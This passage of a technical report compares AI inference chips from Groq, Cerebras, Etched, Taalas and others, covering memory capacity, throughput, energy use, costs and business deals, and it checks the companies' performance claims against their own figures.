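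HBM's price per gigabyte also rose by 35% between 2023 and 2025, according to Ma and Patterson, while ordinary DRAM became much cheaper before prices of all memory surged in 2026. More expensive HBM makes SRAM somewhat more competitive, but HBM would have to become many times more expensive to offset SRAM's lower capacity.

SambaNova, another startup, avoided the capacity problem by combining several kinds of memory. Its chips are reconfigurable, so software can connect blocks of memory and arithmetic units into a pipeline suited to the model. SambaNova's SN40L, from 2023, has about 520 megabytes of SRAM, 64 gigabytes of HBM and up to 1.5 terabytes of ordinary DRAM per chip. SRAM holds the data in active use, HBM holds the current model, and DRAM holds other models until a user asks for them. Two chips could hold a 70-billion-weight model in HBM, but weights that don't fit in SRAM again have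 to cross a narrower connection.

### Nvidia licenses Groq's design and pairs it with GPUs

In December 2025 Groq announced that Nvidia had licensed its inference technology and that Ross, its president Sunny Madra and other staff would join Nvidia. The license is non-exclusive, and Groq remains an independent company with its own cloud service. w.media's *Nvidia licenses Groq’s tech for AI inference in US$ 20 billion deal* (2026) puts the value at $20 billion, in line with a CNBC report cited in IEEE ComSoc's *Groq and Nvidia in non-exclusive AI Inference technology licensing agreement* (2025).

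Nvidia presented the Groq 3 chip in March 2026. Samsung makes it with a 4-nanometer process, and it pushed one of Nvidia's own planned chips off the schedule, according to 3DTested (2026). In August Nvidia said that the Groq 3 LPX rack was in full production and that the cloud company Nebius would be the first to offer it.

The rack works beside Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs. Nvidia describes three ways to divide the work:

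| Arrangement | Rubin GPUs | Groq chips | What crosses between the racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prefill and decode | Read the prompt and build the KV cache | Do all of decode | The KV cache, once per turn |
| Separate attention and feed-forward | Hold the KV cache and do attention | Do the feed-forward layers | Intermediate results, in every layer of full attention |
| Speculative decoding | Run the large model and check the drafts | Run a small model that drafts tokens | Draft tokens and corrections |

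Separating attention from the feed-forward layers puts each kind of data in the memory that suits it. The feed-forward weights stay the same size however many people use the model, so an operator knows in advance how much SRAM to provide. The KV cache grows with every user and every token, and a Rubin rack has about 20 terabytes of HBM to hold it. If the feed-forward weights make up two-thirds of a 2-trillion-weight model, they still need about 10 Groq racks at 8 bits per weight. Drafting needs far less SRAM, because only the small model has to fit.

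GPUs don't finish their work at exactly predictable times, but Groq chips follow a fixed timetable. ServeTheHome reports that Nvidia puts a reprogrammable chip between them to handle this mismatch. Mixture-of-experts models are also hard to fit to a fixed timetable, because the experts a token needs become known only while the model runs.

The license suggests that Nvidia considers speed for individual users valuable enough to need its own hardware. The case for Groq's design is still limited, because Nvidia sells the chips as an addition to GPUs and still recommends GPUs alone for high-volume work. AMD and Cerebras have since announced a joint inference product that they promise will have both low latency and high throughput, which suggests a similar division of work between chips.

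### Cerebras's stock offering and its customers

Cerebras sold 30 million shares at $185 each in May 2026. Including the extra shares its banks had the right to buy, the offering raised $6.4 billion, which Cerebras (2026) calls the largest ever by a semiconductor company. Its biggest contract is with OpenAI, which agreed to deploy 750 megawatts of Cerebras computing power in a deal worth more than $20 billion. The two companies also plan to design future OpenAI models and Cerebras hardware together. If OpenAI shaped some of its models to fit the wafer, that would ease the capacity problem but also tie those models more closely to one kind of chip.

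Amazon and Oracle have also signed agreements with Cerebras, as did Microsoft in the autumn. Wheatley (2026), in *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*, reports adjusted third-quarter revenue of $230.9 million, up 70% from a year earlier. Undelivered orders came to $26 billion, much of it from OpenAI. At the third quarter's pace, Cerebras would need about 28 years to deliver them all. In its second-quarter results, the company said it plans to more than triple its revenue in 2027.

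These contracts show that large buyers will pay for speed, but they come from few customers. Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO* reports that two customers supplied 86% of Cerebras's revenue in the accounts the company filed before the offering. Cerebras also still loses money. Its adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was −14%, better than the −24% it had forecast.

The size of this market will depend partly on whether users are waiting for the answer. Stratechery argues that fast chips suit people who ask questions and read the replies, but that AI agents will increasingly work without supervision, perhaps overnight, and will need large, cheap memory for long histories more than speed. Nvidia argues that agents do need speed, because delays add up when an agent calls a model hundreds of times in sequence. Both can be right, because only a supervised agent keeps its user waiting.

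## Etched and HaShiFlex: fixing part of the model in hardware

Groq's and Cerebras's chips can run any model that fits in their memory, but two other designs are more restricted. Three Harvard dropouts founded the startup Etched in 2022, according to its investor Kleiner Perkins. Etched set out to build a chip called Sohu that would run only transformers but would still load their weights from memory. HaShiFlex, a research design from Brown University and Nvidia, builds nearly all the weights of one image-recognition model into the circuits and lets users rewrite only the last layer.

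### Etched's 2024 claims

In June 2024 Etched announced that a server with eight Sohu chips could process over 500,000 tokens per second with Llama 3 70B. TechPowerUp (2024) gives the company's comparison figures as 25,000 for eight H100s and an estimated 43,000 for eight B200s. Etched also argued that if a company spends $10 billion running a model, a 1% saving would pay for a custom chip project costing $50 to $100 million.

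The 500,000 figure is the total throughput for all users, on requests with 2,048 input tokens and 128 output tokens. It almost certainly counts both input and output tokens, because if it counted only output, each Sohu would need about 75 times the H200's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. One token in 17 is output, so the claim comes to about 3,700 output tokens per second per chip.

Even on that reading, each Sohu would have to sustain about 8.8 quadrillion operations per second, over four times the H200's 8-bit peak. Etched said the gain would come from having many more multipliers than a GPU and keeping over 90% of them busy, compared with about 30% on a GPU.

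These numbers must have been projections, because Etched's first prototype chip came off the production line in 2026, well over a year after the announcement, according to *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026).

### How much of a GPU does the multiplying?

Etched supported its claim by counting transistors. An H100 has 528 matrix units, each containing 512 circuits that multiply two numbers and add the result to a sum. At about 10,000 transistors each, these circuits use 2.7 billion of the chip's 80 billion transistors. Etched puts the share at 3.3% and says that programmability takes up most of the rest.

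The count is reasonable and fits Ho and colleagues' estimate of the H100's overhead, but Etched's explanation for the other 97% of the transistors is weaker. On-chip memory normally needs six transistors per bit, so the H100's 50-megabyte shared cache takes about 2.4 billion transistors, nearly as many as all the multipliers. The chip also needs smaller memories beside the multipliers, connections to HBM, and links to other GPUs. A transformer-only chip needs most of this hardware too.

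Programmability doesn't have to take much space, since the control circuits in Google's first TPU and Groq's chip are tiny. GPUs have more overhead, but a designer can remove much of it without restricting the chip to transformers.

### Would more multipliers help?

Adding multipliers is useful only if memory can supply them with data. Etched argued that memory can supply enough, because operators can process one user's prompt in the same pass as the next token for many other users. In its example, a single pass covers 2,048 prompt tokens from one user and one new token for each of 127 others. At 16 bits, the chip reads 140 gigabytes of weights and 72 gigabytes of KV cache, and does 304 trillion operations. An H200 would need about seven times its arithmetic speed to use all its memory bandwidth on this work.

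Etched's formula assumes 64 layers, but Llama 3 70B has 80. Correcting this raises the cache to only 90 gigabytes and doesn't change the conclusion. A rough check also supports the claimed throughput. To process 500,000 tokens per second, the server would run 230 such passes per second. With weights and cache at 8 bits, each chip would need to read about 3.3 terabytes per second, which is less than the H200's memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second.

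But the argument depends on long prompts and short answers. In long agent sessions, most of the input is already in the KV cache, so there is little prompt left to process. With 100,000 tokens of context stored at 16 bits, Llama 3.1 70B has to read 33 gigabytes of cache for every token it writes. However many multipliers it had, a chip with the H200's bandwidth could then write at most about 146 tokens per second across all its users, which is 1/25 of the rate Etched's headline implies.

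### Etched in 2026

Etched now sells a different kind of product. In its July 2026 press release, which appears in StorageNewsletter's *Etched Raises $300M at a $10.3 Billion Valuation to Scale Production* (2026), Etched calls its hardware "architecture-agnostic". The hardware runs mixture-of-experts models from DeepSeek and Qwen, and Mamba, which is not a transformer. In 2024 Etched had warned that its chips would be useless if models like Mamba replaced transformers. Deutscher calls the change a pivot, while Kleiner Perkins says the company's thesis "expanded to inference more broadly".

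The company's explanation of its advantage has changed as well. Etched's *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026) identifies heat as the main obstacle. Etched says AI chips often sustain less than half of their peak arithmetic speed because they slow down to avoid overheating. Etched's own chip runs its multipliers at under half the usual voltage. Since energy rises with the square of the voltage, this should cut the energy per operation to less than a quarter. Transistors switch more slowly at low voltage, though, so the chip needs more of them to do the same work in the same time.

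Etched claims that the chip can sustain over 80% of its peak speed on mixture-of-experts models with trillions of weights. Etched also links the SRAM of many chips into one shared pool and uses HBM for capacity. Low voltage and shared SRAM would work for any model that consists mainly of matrix multiplication, not only transformers.

StorageNewsletter's *Etched Raises $700 Million at a $21 Billion Valuation* (2026) reports that Etched has more than $1 billion in customer contracts and delivered its first rack in July to Jane Street, a trading firm. There is little independent evidence of the chip's performance. eWeek's *Etched’s AI Chip Contracts Top $1B Ahead of First Shipments* noted that the company had released no third-party benchmark results. In August Jane Street, which led the $700 million funding round, said it had tested the chip and was pleased with the early results, but it gave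 no figures. Buyers still cannot compare Etched's tokens per dollar or per joule with those of a B200.

### What changed in models after 2023

Etched's bet depended on model architectures staying stable for years, because the company needed three years to deliver its first rack. In 2024 it argued that GPT-2 and Llama 3, released five years apart, were nearly identical except in scale. It was broadly right, because transformers still make up most of Google's TPU workload. But designers have changed much inside the transformer, and some have replaced parts of it.

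| Change | What is new in the calculation | Likely effect on a transformer-only chip |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | The model chooses a few blocks of weights for each token as it runs | Needs flexible routing between chips; extra multipliers help less |
| Compressed attention, as in DeepSeek-V3 | Extra matrix multiplications rebuild the keys and values from a smaller cache | Harmless if software sets the order of steps; fatal if the circuits do |
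| 4-bit numbers | Multipliers handle shorter numbers | Lower speed if the chip handles only 8 bits or more |
| Hybrid models | Some layers keep a running summary of fixed size instead of a KV cache | The chip can't run those layers |

Mixture-of-experts models would have reduced Sohu's advantage even if it ran them perfectly. Each token uses only a few experts, but a large batch reads nearly all of them. As a result, a chip running gpt-oss-120b does about 23 times less arithmetic per byte of weights than it would with a dense model, which uses every weight for every token. Sohu's extra multipliers would have waited for memory more often.

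DeepSeek-V3's attention has the opposite effect, because it does more arithmetic to reduce memory traffic, which would suit a chip with many multipliers. Etched said that Sohu could handle "tweaks to future models" but did not say how large those tweaks could be.

Shorter number formats can hurt a programmable chip just as badly, as Ironwood's lack of 4-bit arithmetic showed.

Hybrid models, which combine state-space layers with ordinary attention layers, were the clearest threat to the original design. State-space models such as Mamba update a fixed-size summary of the text as they read it, so their memory traffic per token doesn't grow with the length of the conversation. Even a few state-space layers make a model unusable on a chip that can't run them. AI21 Labs released a hybrid called Jamba in March 2024, three months before Etched announced Sohu.

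### The case that matrix multiplication is enough

All of these models still spend most of their arithmetic on multiplying matrices. Experts are ordinary weight matrices, DeepSeek's attention adds more matrix multiplications, and state-space layers contain them too. Google's TPUs have kept the same basic layout through all these changes. This is a good argument for chips that fix matrix multiplication and leave the rest to software, as TPUs do, but not for chips that also fix the order of steps in a transformer.

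A transformer-only chip could still have two advantages. The first is simpler software. Etched pointed out that rival chipmakers had spent billions of dollars on compilers for arbitrary programs, while it would have to write code only for transformers. The second is tighter scheduling, which would keep more of the multipliers busy. But Etched now claims over 80% utilization on a chip that also runs Mamba, which suggests that most of the scheduling gain didn't require a transformer-only design.

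Etched also expected hardware to influence model design. If transformers ran far more cheaply on Sohu than any alternative ran on a GPU, AI companies would have a reason to stay with transformers. That is plausible for a widely used chip, but a startup with no chips on the market has little influence over model designers. Google is in a stronger position because it designs both Gemini and the TPU. It reportedly plans to build part of Gemini's architecture into a chip, and if it does, its researchers can keep later models compatible with that chip.

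### HaShiFlex: multiplying with wires

*HaShiFlex* (Herbst, Pellauer and Reda, 2025) goes further than Etched by fixing the weights themselves. Its design relies on multiplying by powers of two, which in binary only shifts the digits. The number 5 is 101 in binary, and 5 × 8 = 40 is 101000, the same digits moved three places to the left. A circuit that always multiplies by 8 can connect each input wire to the output three places higher and set the lowest three outputs to zero, so the multiplication needs no transistors.

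This works only if the weight never changes. A chip that loads its weights needs a circuit that can shift by any amount, which takes up space and uses energy. If the weights are fixed, the chip needs circuits only for the additions. For example, if the inputs are 5, 3 and 6 and their weights are 8, 2 and ½, the wiring produces 40, 6 and 3, and two adders combine them into 49.

The drawback is that every weight has to be a power of two. A weight of 6 must become 4 or 8. The designer could build 6 as 4 + 2, but that takes another adder for each such weight and would roughly double the size of the design. Herbst and colleagues accepted the rounding errors and retrained the model to compensate.

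HaShiFlex uses MobileNetV2, a small model that sorts images into 1,000 categories. It is a convolutional network, which slides small sets of weights across an image to detect patterns. HaShiFlex lays out these steps side by side, with separate adders for each position in the image, so it builds the same weight into the chip many times.

MobileNetV2 needs about 320 million multiply-adds per image. An ordinary 8-bit multiply-add circuit takes 31 square micrometers in the 7-nanometer process the researchers used, so 320 million of them would cover about 10,000 square millimeters, about 12 times the area of the largest chip that standard equipment can print. When the weights are built into the wiring, each multiply-add takes about 2 square micrometers, and the whole network except the last layer fits in 549 square millimeters.

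Removing weights shrinks the circuit further. GPUs often can't take full advantage of weights set to zero, but here the designer leaves out the adder for each removed weight. Herbst and colleagues removed 60% of the weights before accuracy fell sharply, which cut the area to 219 square millimeters.

### Accuracy and speed

On ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, the original MobileNetV2's first guess was correct for 72% of images. With power-of-two weights and 8-bit inputs, accuracy fell to 68%, so the model made about one-seventh more mistakes. Shorter inputs would make the adders smaller, but accuracy fell to 66% at 7 bits and to 56% or less at 6 bits.

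The researchers compared two versions of the design with an H100:

| | HaShiFlex, last layer programmable | Fully fixed version | H100, as the researchers estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images per second | 1.21 million | 4.0 million | about 60,000 |
| Speed relative to the H100 | 20 times | 67 times | 1 |
| Chip area (square millimeters) | 880 | 550 | 814 |
| Copies of the network on the chip | 4 | 1 | – |

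The last layer needs only 0.4% as much arithmetic as the other layers, yet it limits the speed of the flexible version because the small programmable unit that runs it takes 3,300 clock cycles per image. Adding a few more of these units would probably recover much of the lost speed, and each takes up only 0.24 square millimeters.

The 20-fold lead over the H100 is much less certain than it appears in the table. The only GPU measurement Herbst and colleagues cite is 65,045 images per second for an H200 running ResNet-50, which needs about 13 times as much arithmetic per image as MobileNetV2. If the GPU kept its multipliers equally busy on MobileNetV2, it would process about 800,000 images per second, and HaShiFlex would be only 1.5 times as fast. A real GPU would probably be slower, because MobileNetV2's many small operations are a poor fit for large matrix units. The true lead could be anywhere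 between 1.5-fold and 20-fold.

Four copies would also be too large for one chip, since together they take up 880 square millimeters and the researchers give 850 as the limit. Three copies would fit and process about 910,000 images per second. Fitting a fourth would require removing more weights, and accuracy drops quickly when more than 60% are removed.

These areas come from software that converts a design into logic gates. Nobody has manufactured the chip, and the researchers did not lay out the physical wiring, which could take up a lot of space in a design that replaces multipliers with wires.

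### What a programmable last layer can change

The fixed layers of HaShiFlex turn an image into 1,280 numbers that describe its features. The last layer converts these numbers into a score for each category, so a user can adapt the chip to new categories by loading new weights for that layer alone.

Herbst and colleagues tested this by retraining the last layer on five other image collections with all the other layers frozen. They report that the chip's version of the model could still learn new tasks, such as identifying flowers, pets and food. It did much worse on two collections of images only 32 pixels on each side, but so did the original MobileNetV2.

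The new last layer lets the chip do new tasks, but it probably can't recover the accuracy lost on ImageNet. That layer already used full 32-bit numbers when the model scored 68%, so the loss comes from the layers that users cannot change.

The researchers defend their choice of model by noting that MobileNetV2 and its successor, MobileNetV3, have remained among the best models for their size since 2019. That may be long enough for a factory camera that does one job for years. But designers of small models have since released MobileNetV4, and the same paper quotes a benchmark result for it.

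Herbst and colleagues suggest transformers as future work. Based on their figures, at 2 square micrometers per weight, Llama 3 8B would cover about 16,000 square millimeters, or 19 chips of the largest printable size. Attention also multiplies queries by keys, which both change with the text, so it would still need real multipliers and memory for the KV cache. To fit the whole model on one chip, the circuitry for each weight would have to be at least 19 times smaller.

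## Taalas HC1: one model's weights built into a chip

In February 2026 the Toronto startup Taalas presented the HC1, a chip with all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B built in. The chip covers 815 square millimeters, or about 0.1 square micrometers per weight. HaShiFlex's circuits take about 2 square micrometers per weight, roughly 20 times as much, which is too much for a model of this size to fit on one chip. The HC1 has been manufactured, and the public can try it through a chatbot.

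Taalas's chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, previously founded the AI chip company Tenstorrent. Bajic writes in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that a team of 24 people spent $30 million on the HC1, out of more than $200 million raised. *AI inference cast in silicon*, from heise online, calls that very little for a chip with 53 billion transistors.

### What is on the chip

The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the HC1 with its 6-nanometer process. In The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference*, Bajic and his head of products, Paresh Kharya, describe two kinds of memory on the chip. Read-only memory (ROM) holds the weights and does the multiplication. SRAM holds whatever changes during use, mainly the KV cache and adapters, which are small corrections to the weights.

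Taalas has not published the chip's layout. *How Taalas "prints" LLM onto a chip?* (2026), an outsider's explanation, describes the model's 32 layers as laid out one after another, with each layer's results passing directly to the next. That would mean the HC1 has a dataflow architecture.

The chip has no HBM and needs no liquid cooling. Bajic told The Next Platform that one card uses about 200 watts and a ten-card server uses 2,500 watts, which leaves about 500 watts for the server's ordinary processors and other parts. Some reports give 250 watts per card, probably because they divide the server's total by ten.

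### How read-only memory can multiply

Ordinary ROM stores one bit per transistor. Each cell's value depends on whether its transistor connects to a shared wire called the bit line, according to MSOE's lecture slides *ROM* (2021). A photomask permanently sets those connections during manufacturing. Computers typically use ROM for startup instructions.

Designers have put more than one bit in a cell before. Intel's 8087 math chip of 1980 stored one of four values, or two bits, in each ROM transistor, which doubled the density (*Two bits per transistor*, 2018).

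Bajic says that one transistor in the HC1 both stores a four-bit weight and multiplies by it, and that the method is "fully digital". Taalas keeps the details secret, so any explanation of the method is an inference. The most plausible one comes from outsiders who have read Taalas's patent applications.

A four-bit weight can have only 16 values, so when the chip multiplies an incoming number by a layer's thousands of weights, there are only 16 possible products. One shared set of multipliers could calculate all 16 and send each along its own wire. Each weight would then be a single transistor connected to the wire that carries the right product.

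Suppose the input is 7 and the first four weights are 3, 5, 12 and 3. The shared multipliers produce 0, 7, 14, 21 and so on up to 105. The transistors for the two weights of 3 connect to the wire carrying 21, the transistor for 5 to the wire carrying 35, and the transistor for 12 to the wire carrying 84. For a matrix 4,096 weights wide, the chip would do 16 multiplications per input instead of 4,096.

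This reading explains why Taalas uses such short weights. Eight-bit weights would need 256 products and 256 wires for each input, which would take up far more space. It also fits Bajic's remark that the method is digital, because a cell's value would depend on which wire it connects to, not on how much current it lets through. xpu.pub's *Han Solo frozen in Carbonite*, an analyst's account of the technology, likewise lists several bit lines per memory cell as one way Taalas may have raised the density.

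A product has several bits and a single transistor can pass only one at a time, so the chip would probably have to send each product in pieces. It has time to do so because at 17,000 tokens per second it uses each weight only 17,000 times a second, while chips commonly run at about a billion cycles per second.

The chip also has to add up the products, which takes a separate addition for each weight. The HC1 has 53 billion transistors for 8 billion weights, or about 6.6 per weight. If one transistor holds the weight, about 5.6 are left for the adders, the SRAM and everything else.

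### Adapters on a fixed chip

Owners of an HC1 cannot rewrite its weights, but they can add to the results. The usual method is a low-rank adapter, or LoRA, which AI developers also use to adapt models on GPUs. For a weight matrix W and an input x, the chip calculates:

output = Wx + B(Ax)

W stays in ROM. A and B are narrow matrices that the owner trains on new examples and loads into SRAM. In Llama 3.1 8B, a typical square matrix has 4,096 rows and columns, or 16.8 million weights. With an adapter of rank 16, A has 16 rows and B has 16 columns, so together they have only 131,072 numbers.

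Adapters of rank 16 on every layer's attention and feed-forward matrices would add about 42 million numbers, 0.5% of the model. At 16 bits each, they would take 84 megabytes, as much SRAM as the KV cache for 640 tokens. Adapters this small can adjust a model to a format, a tone or a narrow task, but they cannot turn Llama 3.1 8B into a newer model, which differs from it in almost every weight.

Taalas may also use adapters to compensate for errors in the stored model. The forum thread *chat jimmy a nearly instantaneous ai chatbot*, about the company's chatbot, quotes a Taalas patent that describes storing a model in dense but noisy memory and then fine-tuning it to make up for the errors. Taalas has not said whether the HC1 does this.

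xpu.pub suggests a further kind of flexibility, called a codebook. The ROM would store only an index for each weight, and the chip would look up the actual value in a small table that software loads when the chip starts. Under the shared-multiplier explanation, the table would simply supply the 16 numbers by which the chip multiplies each input. Changing an entry changes every weight with that index at once, so a codebook can adjust a model only coarsely.

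xpu.pub concludes that one chip could run the several updates a lab might release within a year of a new model. That seems optimistic. An update that retrains the whole model changes its weights individually, and codebooks and small adapters could only approximate the result.

### Installing a new model

A manufacturer builds a chip from the bottom up, transistors first, then layers of metal wiring. Taalas changes only two of the more than 100 layers for a new model, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). The Next Platform reports that both are metal layers.

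This fits the patent reading, because changing a weight would mean changing which wire a transistor touches. The manufacturer could also, in principle, make wafers in advance without the layers that depend on the model. Chipmakers in the 1980s similarly made partly finished chips and customized them for each buyer with a few layers of wiring.

Taalas says it needs two months to turn a model it has never seen into working cards. The Next Web's *‘No one-size-fits-all’* compares this with six months for a conventional approach, and xpu.pub compares it with the years needed to develop a new generation of GPUs.

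The two-month estimate rests on little public evidence, since Llama 3.1 8B is the only model Taalas has shown in silicon. Even if the estimate is right, it probably applies only to models that suit the existing chip, because the arithmetic circuits and SRAM are in chip layers that don't change. A model with a new kind of layer or a much larger KV cache might need a new base chip, which would take much longer.

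### Who measured 17,000 tokens per second

Taalas's headline figure is 17,000 tokens per second for each user. Notebookcheck gives the exact number as 16,960. Taalas ran this test itself, with about 1,000 tokens of prompt and 1,000 of output. The other speeds in its comparison chart come from several sources:

| System | Tokens per second for one user | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Taalas HC1 | 16,960 | Taalas |
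| Cerebras | 1,936 | Artificial Analysis |
| SambaNova | 916 | Artificial Analysis |
| Groq | 609 | Artificial Analysis |
| Nvidia B200 | 353 | Taalas |
| Nvidia H200 | 230 | Nvidia |

People outside the company who tried the chatbot got similar speeds. heise online reached almost 16,000 tokens per second, and a user in the forum thread reported 15,623, about 8% below Taalas's own figure.

These trials confirm that the HC1 is extremely fast, but they are weaker evidence than a benchmark because the chatbot displays its own speed after each answer, and the forum user copied that number. heise online may have done the same. The forum user's answer took 0.018 seconds, which implies only about 280 tokens, so it doesn't show how fast the chip is in long conversations. Nobody outside Taalas appears to have measured the chip's power use or its speed with many users.

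The comparison with GPUs also mixes number formats. The HC1 stores weights in 3 and 6 bits. If an H200 stored all the weights in 3 bits, it would read only 3 gigabytes per token, and its memory bandwidth would allow up to 1,600 tokens per second for one user. The HC1 would still be about ten times as fast, rather than 74 times.

The HC1 is faster than the H200 for a single user because one request can keep it busy. At 17,000 tokens per second, it does about 270 trillion operations per second, only about a quarter of the H200's peak for 16-bit numbers. Each token takes 59 microseconds, or less than 2 microseconds per layer. A model spread over several GPUs can spend longer than that on network delay alone.

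### Context length and the number of users

Bajic says the HC1's context window is configurable but gives no maximum. The number of transistors limits it. If every transistor that doesn't hold a weight were used for SRAM, at six transistors per bit, the chip could store about 940 megabytes, enough for the KV cache of about 7,200 tokens at 16 bits or 14,300 at 8 bits. The real capacity must be much smaller, because the adders need transistors too.

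At the model's full context length of 131,072 tokens, an 8-bit cache would need almost eight times as many transistors as the whole chip has. So the HC1 can't run the model at that length without reading the cache from outside the chip, which would slow it down.

All users share this limit. In Taalas's test, each conversation grew to about 2,000 tokens, so with an 8-bit cache the chip could hold at most seven such conversations at once, and probably fewer.

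Taalas has not disclosed the HC1's total throughput with many users. If the layers are laid out in sequence, most of them are idle while one user's token passes through, and the chip could use them to process other users' tokens. With seven users, the total might then be several times 17,000 tokens per second. But if the layers share adders or other circuits, the total could be close to 17,000.

A chip this fast can also serve many people one after another. A 500-token answer takes about 29 milliseconds, so the HC1 could write 34 such answers per second without batching, provided that prefill (reading the prompts) takes little time. Taalas gives no figure for prefill. An operator with moderate traffic would get nearly the chip's full efficiency, whereas a GPU needs dozens of simultaneous users to reach its best cost per token.

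### Tokens per joule

At 200 watts and 17,000 tokens per second, the HC1 produces 85 tokens per joule, or 0.012 joules per token. The table compares this with Verma's measurements of an H100 running the same model and with Lambda's MLPerf result for the B200, which is rated at 1,000 watts.

| System | Joules per token | Tokens per joule | HC1's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| HC1, one user | 0.012 | 85 | – |
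| H100, 1 user | 4.03 | 0.25 | 340 times |
| H100, 16 users | 0.29 | 3.4 | 25 times |
| H100, 64 users | 0.091 | 11 | 8 times |
| B200, large batch, at rated power | 0.05 | 20 | 4 times |

The HC1's advantage shrinks from 340-fold to fourfold as the comparison moves to larger GPU batches and better GPU hardware, while the HC1 stays the same. Even the fourfold figure favors Taalas, because the B200's time includes reading the prompts and GPUs usually draw less than their rated power. But if the HC1 can serve several users at once, its lead would be larger than the table shows.

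The comparison also favors the HC1 because the H100 used 16-bit weights. Using the coefficients of Niu and colleagues, four-bit weights would cut the GPU's energy use with 64 users by about a fifth, which would reduce the HC1's advantage from eightfold to about sixfold. The results agree fairly well with the energy budget for such a chip, which allowed a ninefold saving over a GPU with 64 users.

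In Lambda's test, a single B200 produced about 20,000 tokens per second in total, more than the only speed Taalas has disclosed. Someone choosing between the two chips for overnight work, where no one is waiting, would care about this comparison rather than the 48-fold difference for one user.

Bajic also claims that the HC1 uses a tenth of the power and costs a twentieth as much to build, but doesn't name the system he is comparing it with. SiliconANGLE repeats the claim as 73 times the speed of an H200 at one-tenth the power, which would mean 730 times as many tokens per joule. But the H200 is rated at 700 watts, only 3.5 times the HC1's 200 watts. With those figures, the HC1 would still produce about 260 times as many tokens per joule for one user.

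### Quality lost to short weights

A 3-bit weight can take only eight values and a 6-bit weight only 64. Bajic acknowledges that the HC1's answers are somewhat worse than those of the same model on a GPU. He says no standard format for such short numbers existed when Taalas began the design, so the company made its own.

The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* goes further and says the short weights clearly reduce quality. The newsletter's writer worked for Taalas as a contractor on evaluation and quantization, which gives this criticism some credibility. The writer expects the problem to be easy to fix in later chips.

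Taalas has not published benchmark scores for the HC1's version of Llama 3.1 8B, so buyers can't tell how much quality they would lose. That also makes costs harder to compare. If rounding the weights made the model only as good as a smaller one, the HC1 should be compared with a GPU running that smaller model, which would be faster and cheaper than a GPU running Llama 3.1 8B.

The model was also old when the chip came out, since Meta had released it in mid-2024. Bajic says Taalas chose it because it was small and openly available. According to heise online, a compressed version runs, though very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap hobby computer.

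### What a token costs

The Kaitchup gives the HC1's cost as about $0.0075 per million tokens. At 17,000 tokens per second, the chip produces 61 million tokens an hour, which would cost 46 cents. Electricity accounts for 2.5 cents of that, assuming 250 watts at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Over four years, the remainder would pay for about $15,000 of hardware.

An H200 serving 64 users with short contexts would cost about 3 cents per million tokens if it reached its full memory bandwidth, so the HC1's tokens would cost about a quarter as much. Both estimates are for a chip that is busy all the time. The Kaitchup doesn't say whether its figure for the HC1 includes a share of the one-time cost of design and photomasks.

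The newsletter also calls the HC1 13 times cheaper than Cerebras, which charged 10 cents per million tokens for the same model in February 2026. But Taalas had not announced a price for the HC1, so its number is probably a cost, without the profit or the idle hours that a price has to cover.

### The simulated DeepSeek R1

Taalas has also simulated DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion weights, on a group of its chips. The Kaitchup reports that the simulated group produced about 12,000 tokens per second per user at 7.6 cents per million tokens. The Next Platform guesses that the group would need about 35 cards, which matches the 20 billion weights per chip that Taalas plans for its next generation. The model would need 84 cards at the HC1's density.

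Taalas would split the model by layers, with each card running a few layers and passing the result to the next card. The Next Platform reports that ordinary PCI Express connections, which link cards inside a server, are fast enough for this. A token crosses between cards about 34 times, far fewer than when GPUs split every matrix among themselves.

The speed is theoretically possible but would be hard to reach. At 12,000 tokens per second, each token takes 83 microseconds. If each crossing takes one microsecond, as in Erdil's formula, 49 microseconds remain for the model's 61 layers, or 0.8 per layer. The HC1 takes 1.8 microseconds per layer with a much smaller model, so the new chips would have to process each layer more than twice as fast.

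The cost figure also depends on an assumption that Taalas hasn't explained. With one user at a time, 12,000 tokens per second at 7.6 cents per million comes to $3.28 an hour, or about 9 cents for each of the 35 cards. The HC1's cost figure implies 46 cents per card per hour. Unless the new cards cost far less, Taalas must be assuming in its simulation that about five users share the system, each with a token in a different part of it. This is plausible, because most of the cards would otherwise be idle.

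Mixture-of-experts models like R1 suit hardwired chips poorly in one respect. R1 uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for any one token. A GPU stores the unused experts in HBM, but on Taalas's chips they would take up more than 25,000 square millimeters of advanced silicon, most of it idle at any given moment.

### The second generation

In February 2026, Taalas was planning two more products. One was a mid-sized reasoning model on the HC1 platform, which Bajic expected to have in the lab by spring. The other was HC2, a new platform with higher density and standard four-bit floating-point weights, which should lose less quality. The company planned to deploy a model near the leading edge on HC2 in the winter.

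Kharya told The Next Platform that a next-generation chip would hold up to 20 billion weights and that even models with trillions of weights would need only a few tens of chips. But at 20 billion weights per chip, a one-trillion-weight model would need 50 chips and a three-trillion-weight model would need 150.

Neither product seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Taalas lists only the HC1 on its product page and calls it a "technology demonstrator". Developers could apply to use the chip through an online service that Taalas launched as a beta, and anyone could use the chatbot. In August, SiliconANGLE still described the HC1 as a test chip and the HC2 as a design aimed at models of about 20 billion weights.

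### AMD buys the company

On August 6, 2026, AMD announced an agreement to buy Taalas, and the purchase closed on November 17. The Korean news report *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026) gives the price as about $2.9 billion in cash and stock, based on AMD's quarterly filing. Up to about $1.4 billion of that depends on conditions that Taalas has yet to meet, so AMD may pay only about $1.5 billion.

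AMD (2026) plans to add Taalas's technology to its accelerator roadmap and develop systems that combine it with AMD's Instinct GPUs. The announcement also mentions AMD's Helios racks, EPYC processors and ROCm software, but gives no names or dates for products that will use Taalas's technology. AMD describes the technology only as improving "inference dataflows", with fewer bottlenecks in computing and memory, and doesn't mention hardwired weights.

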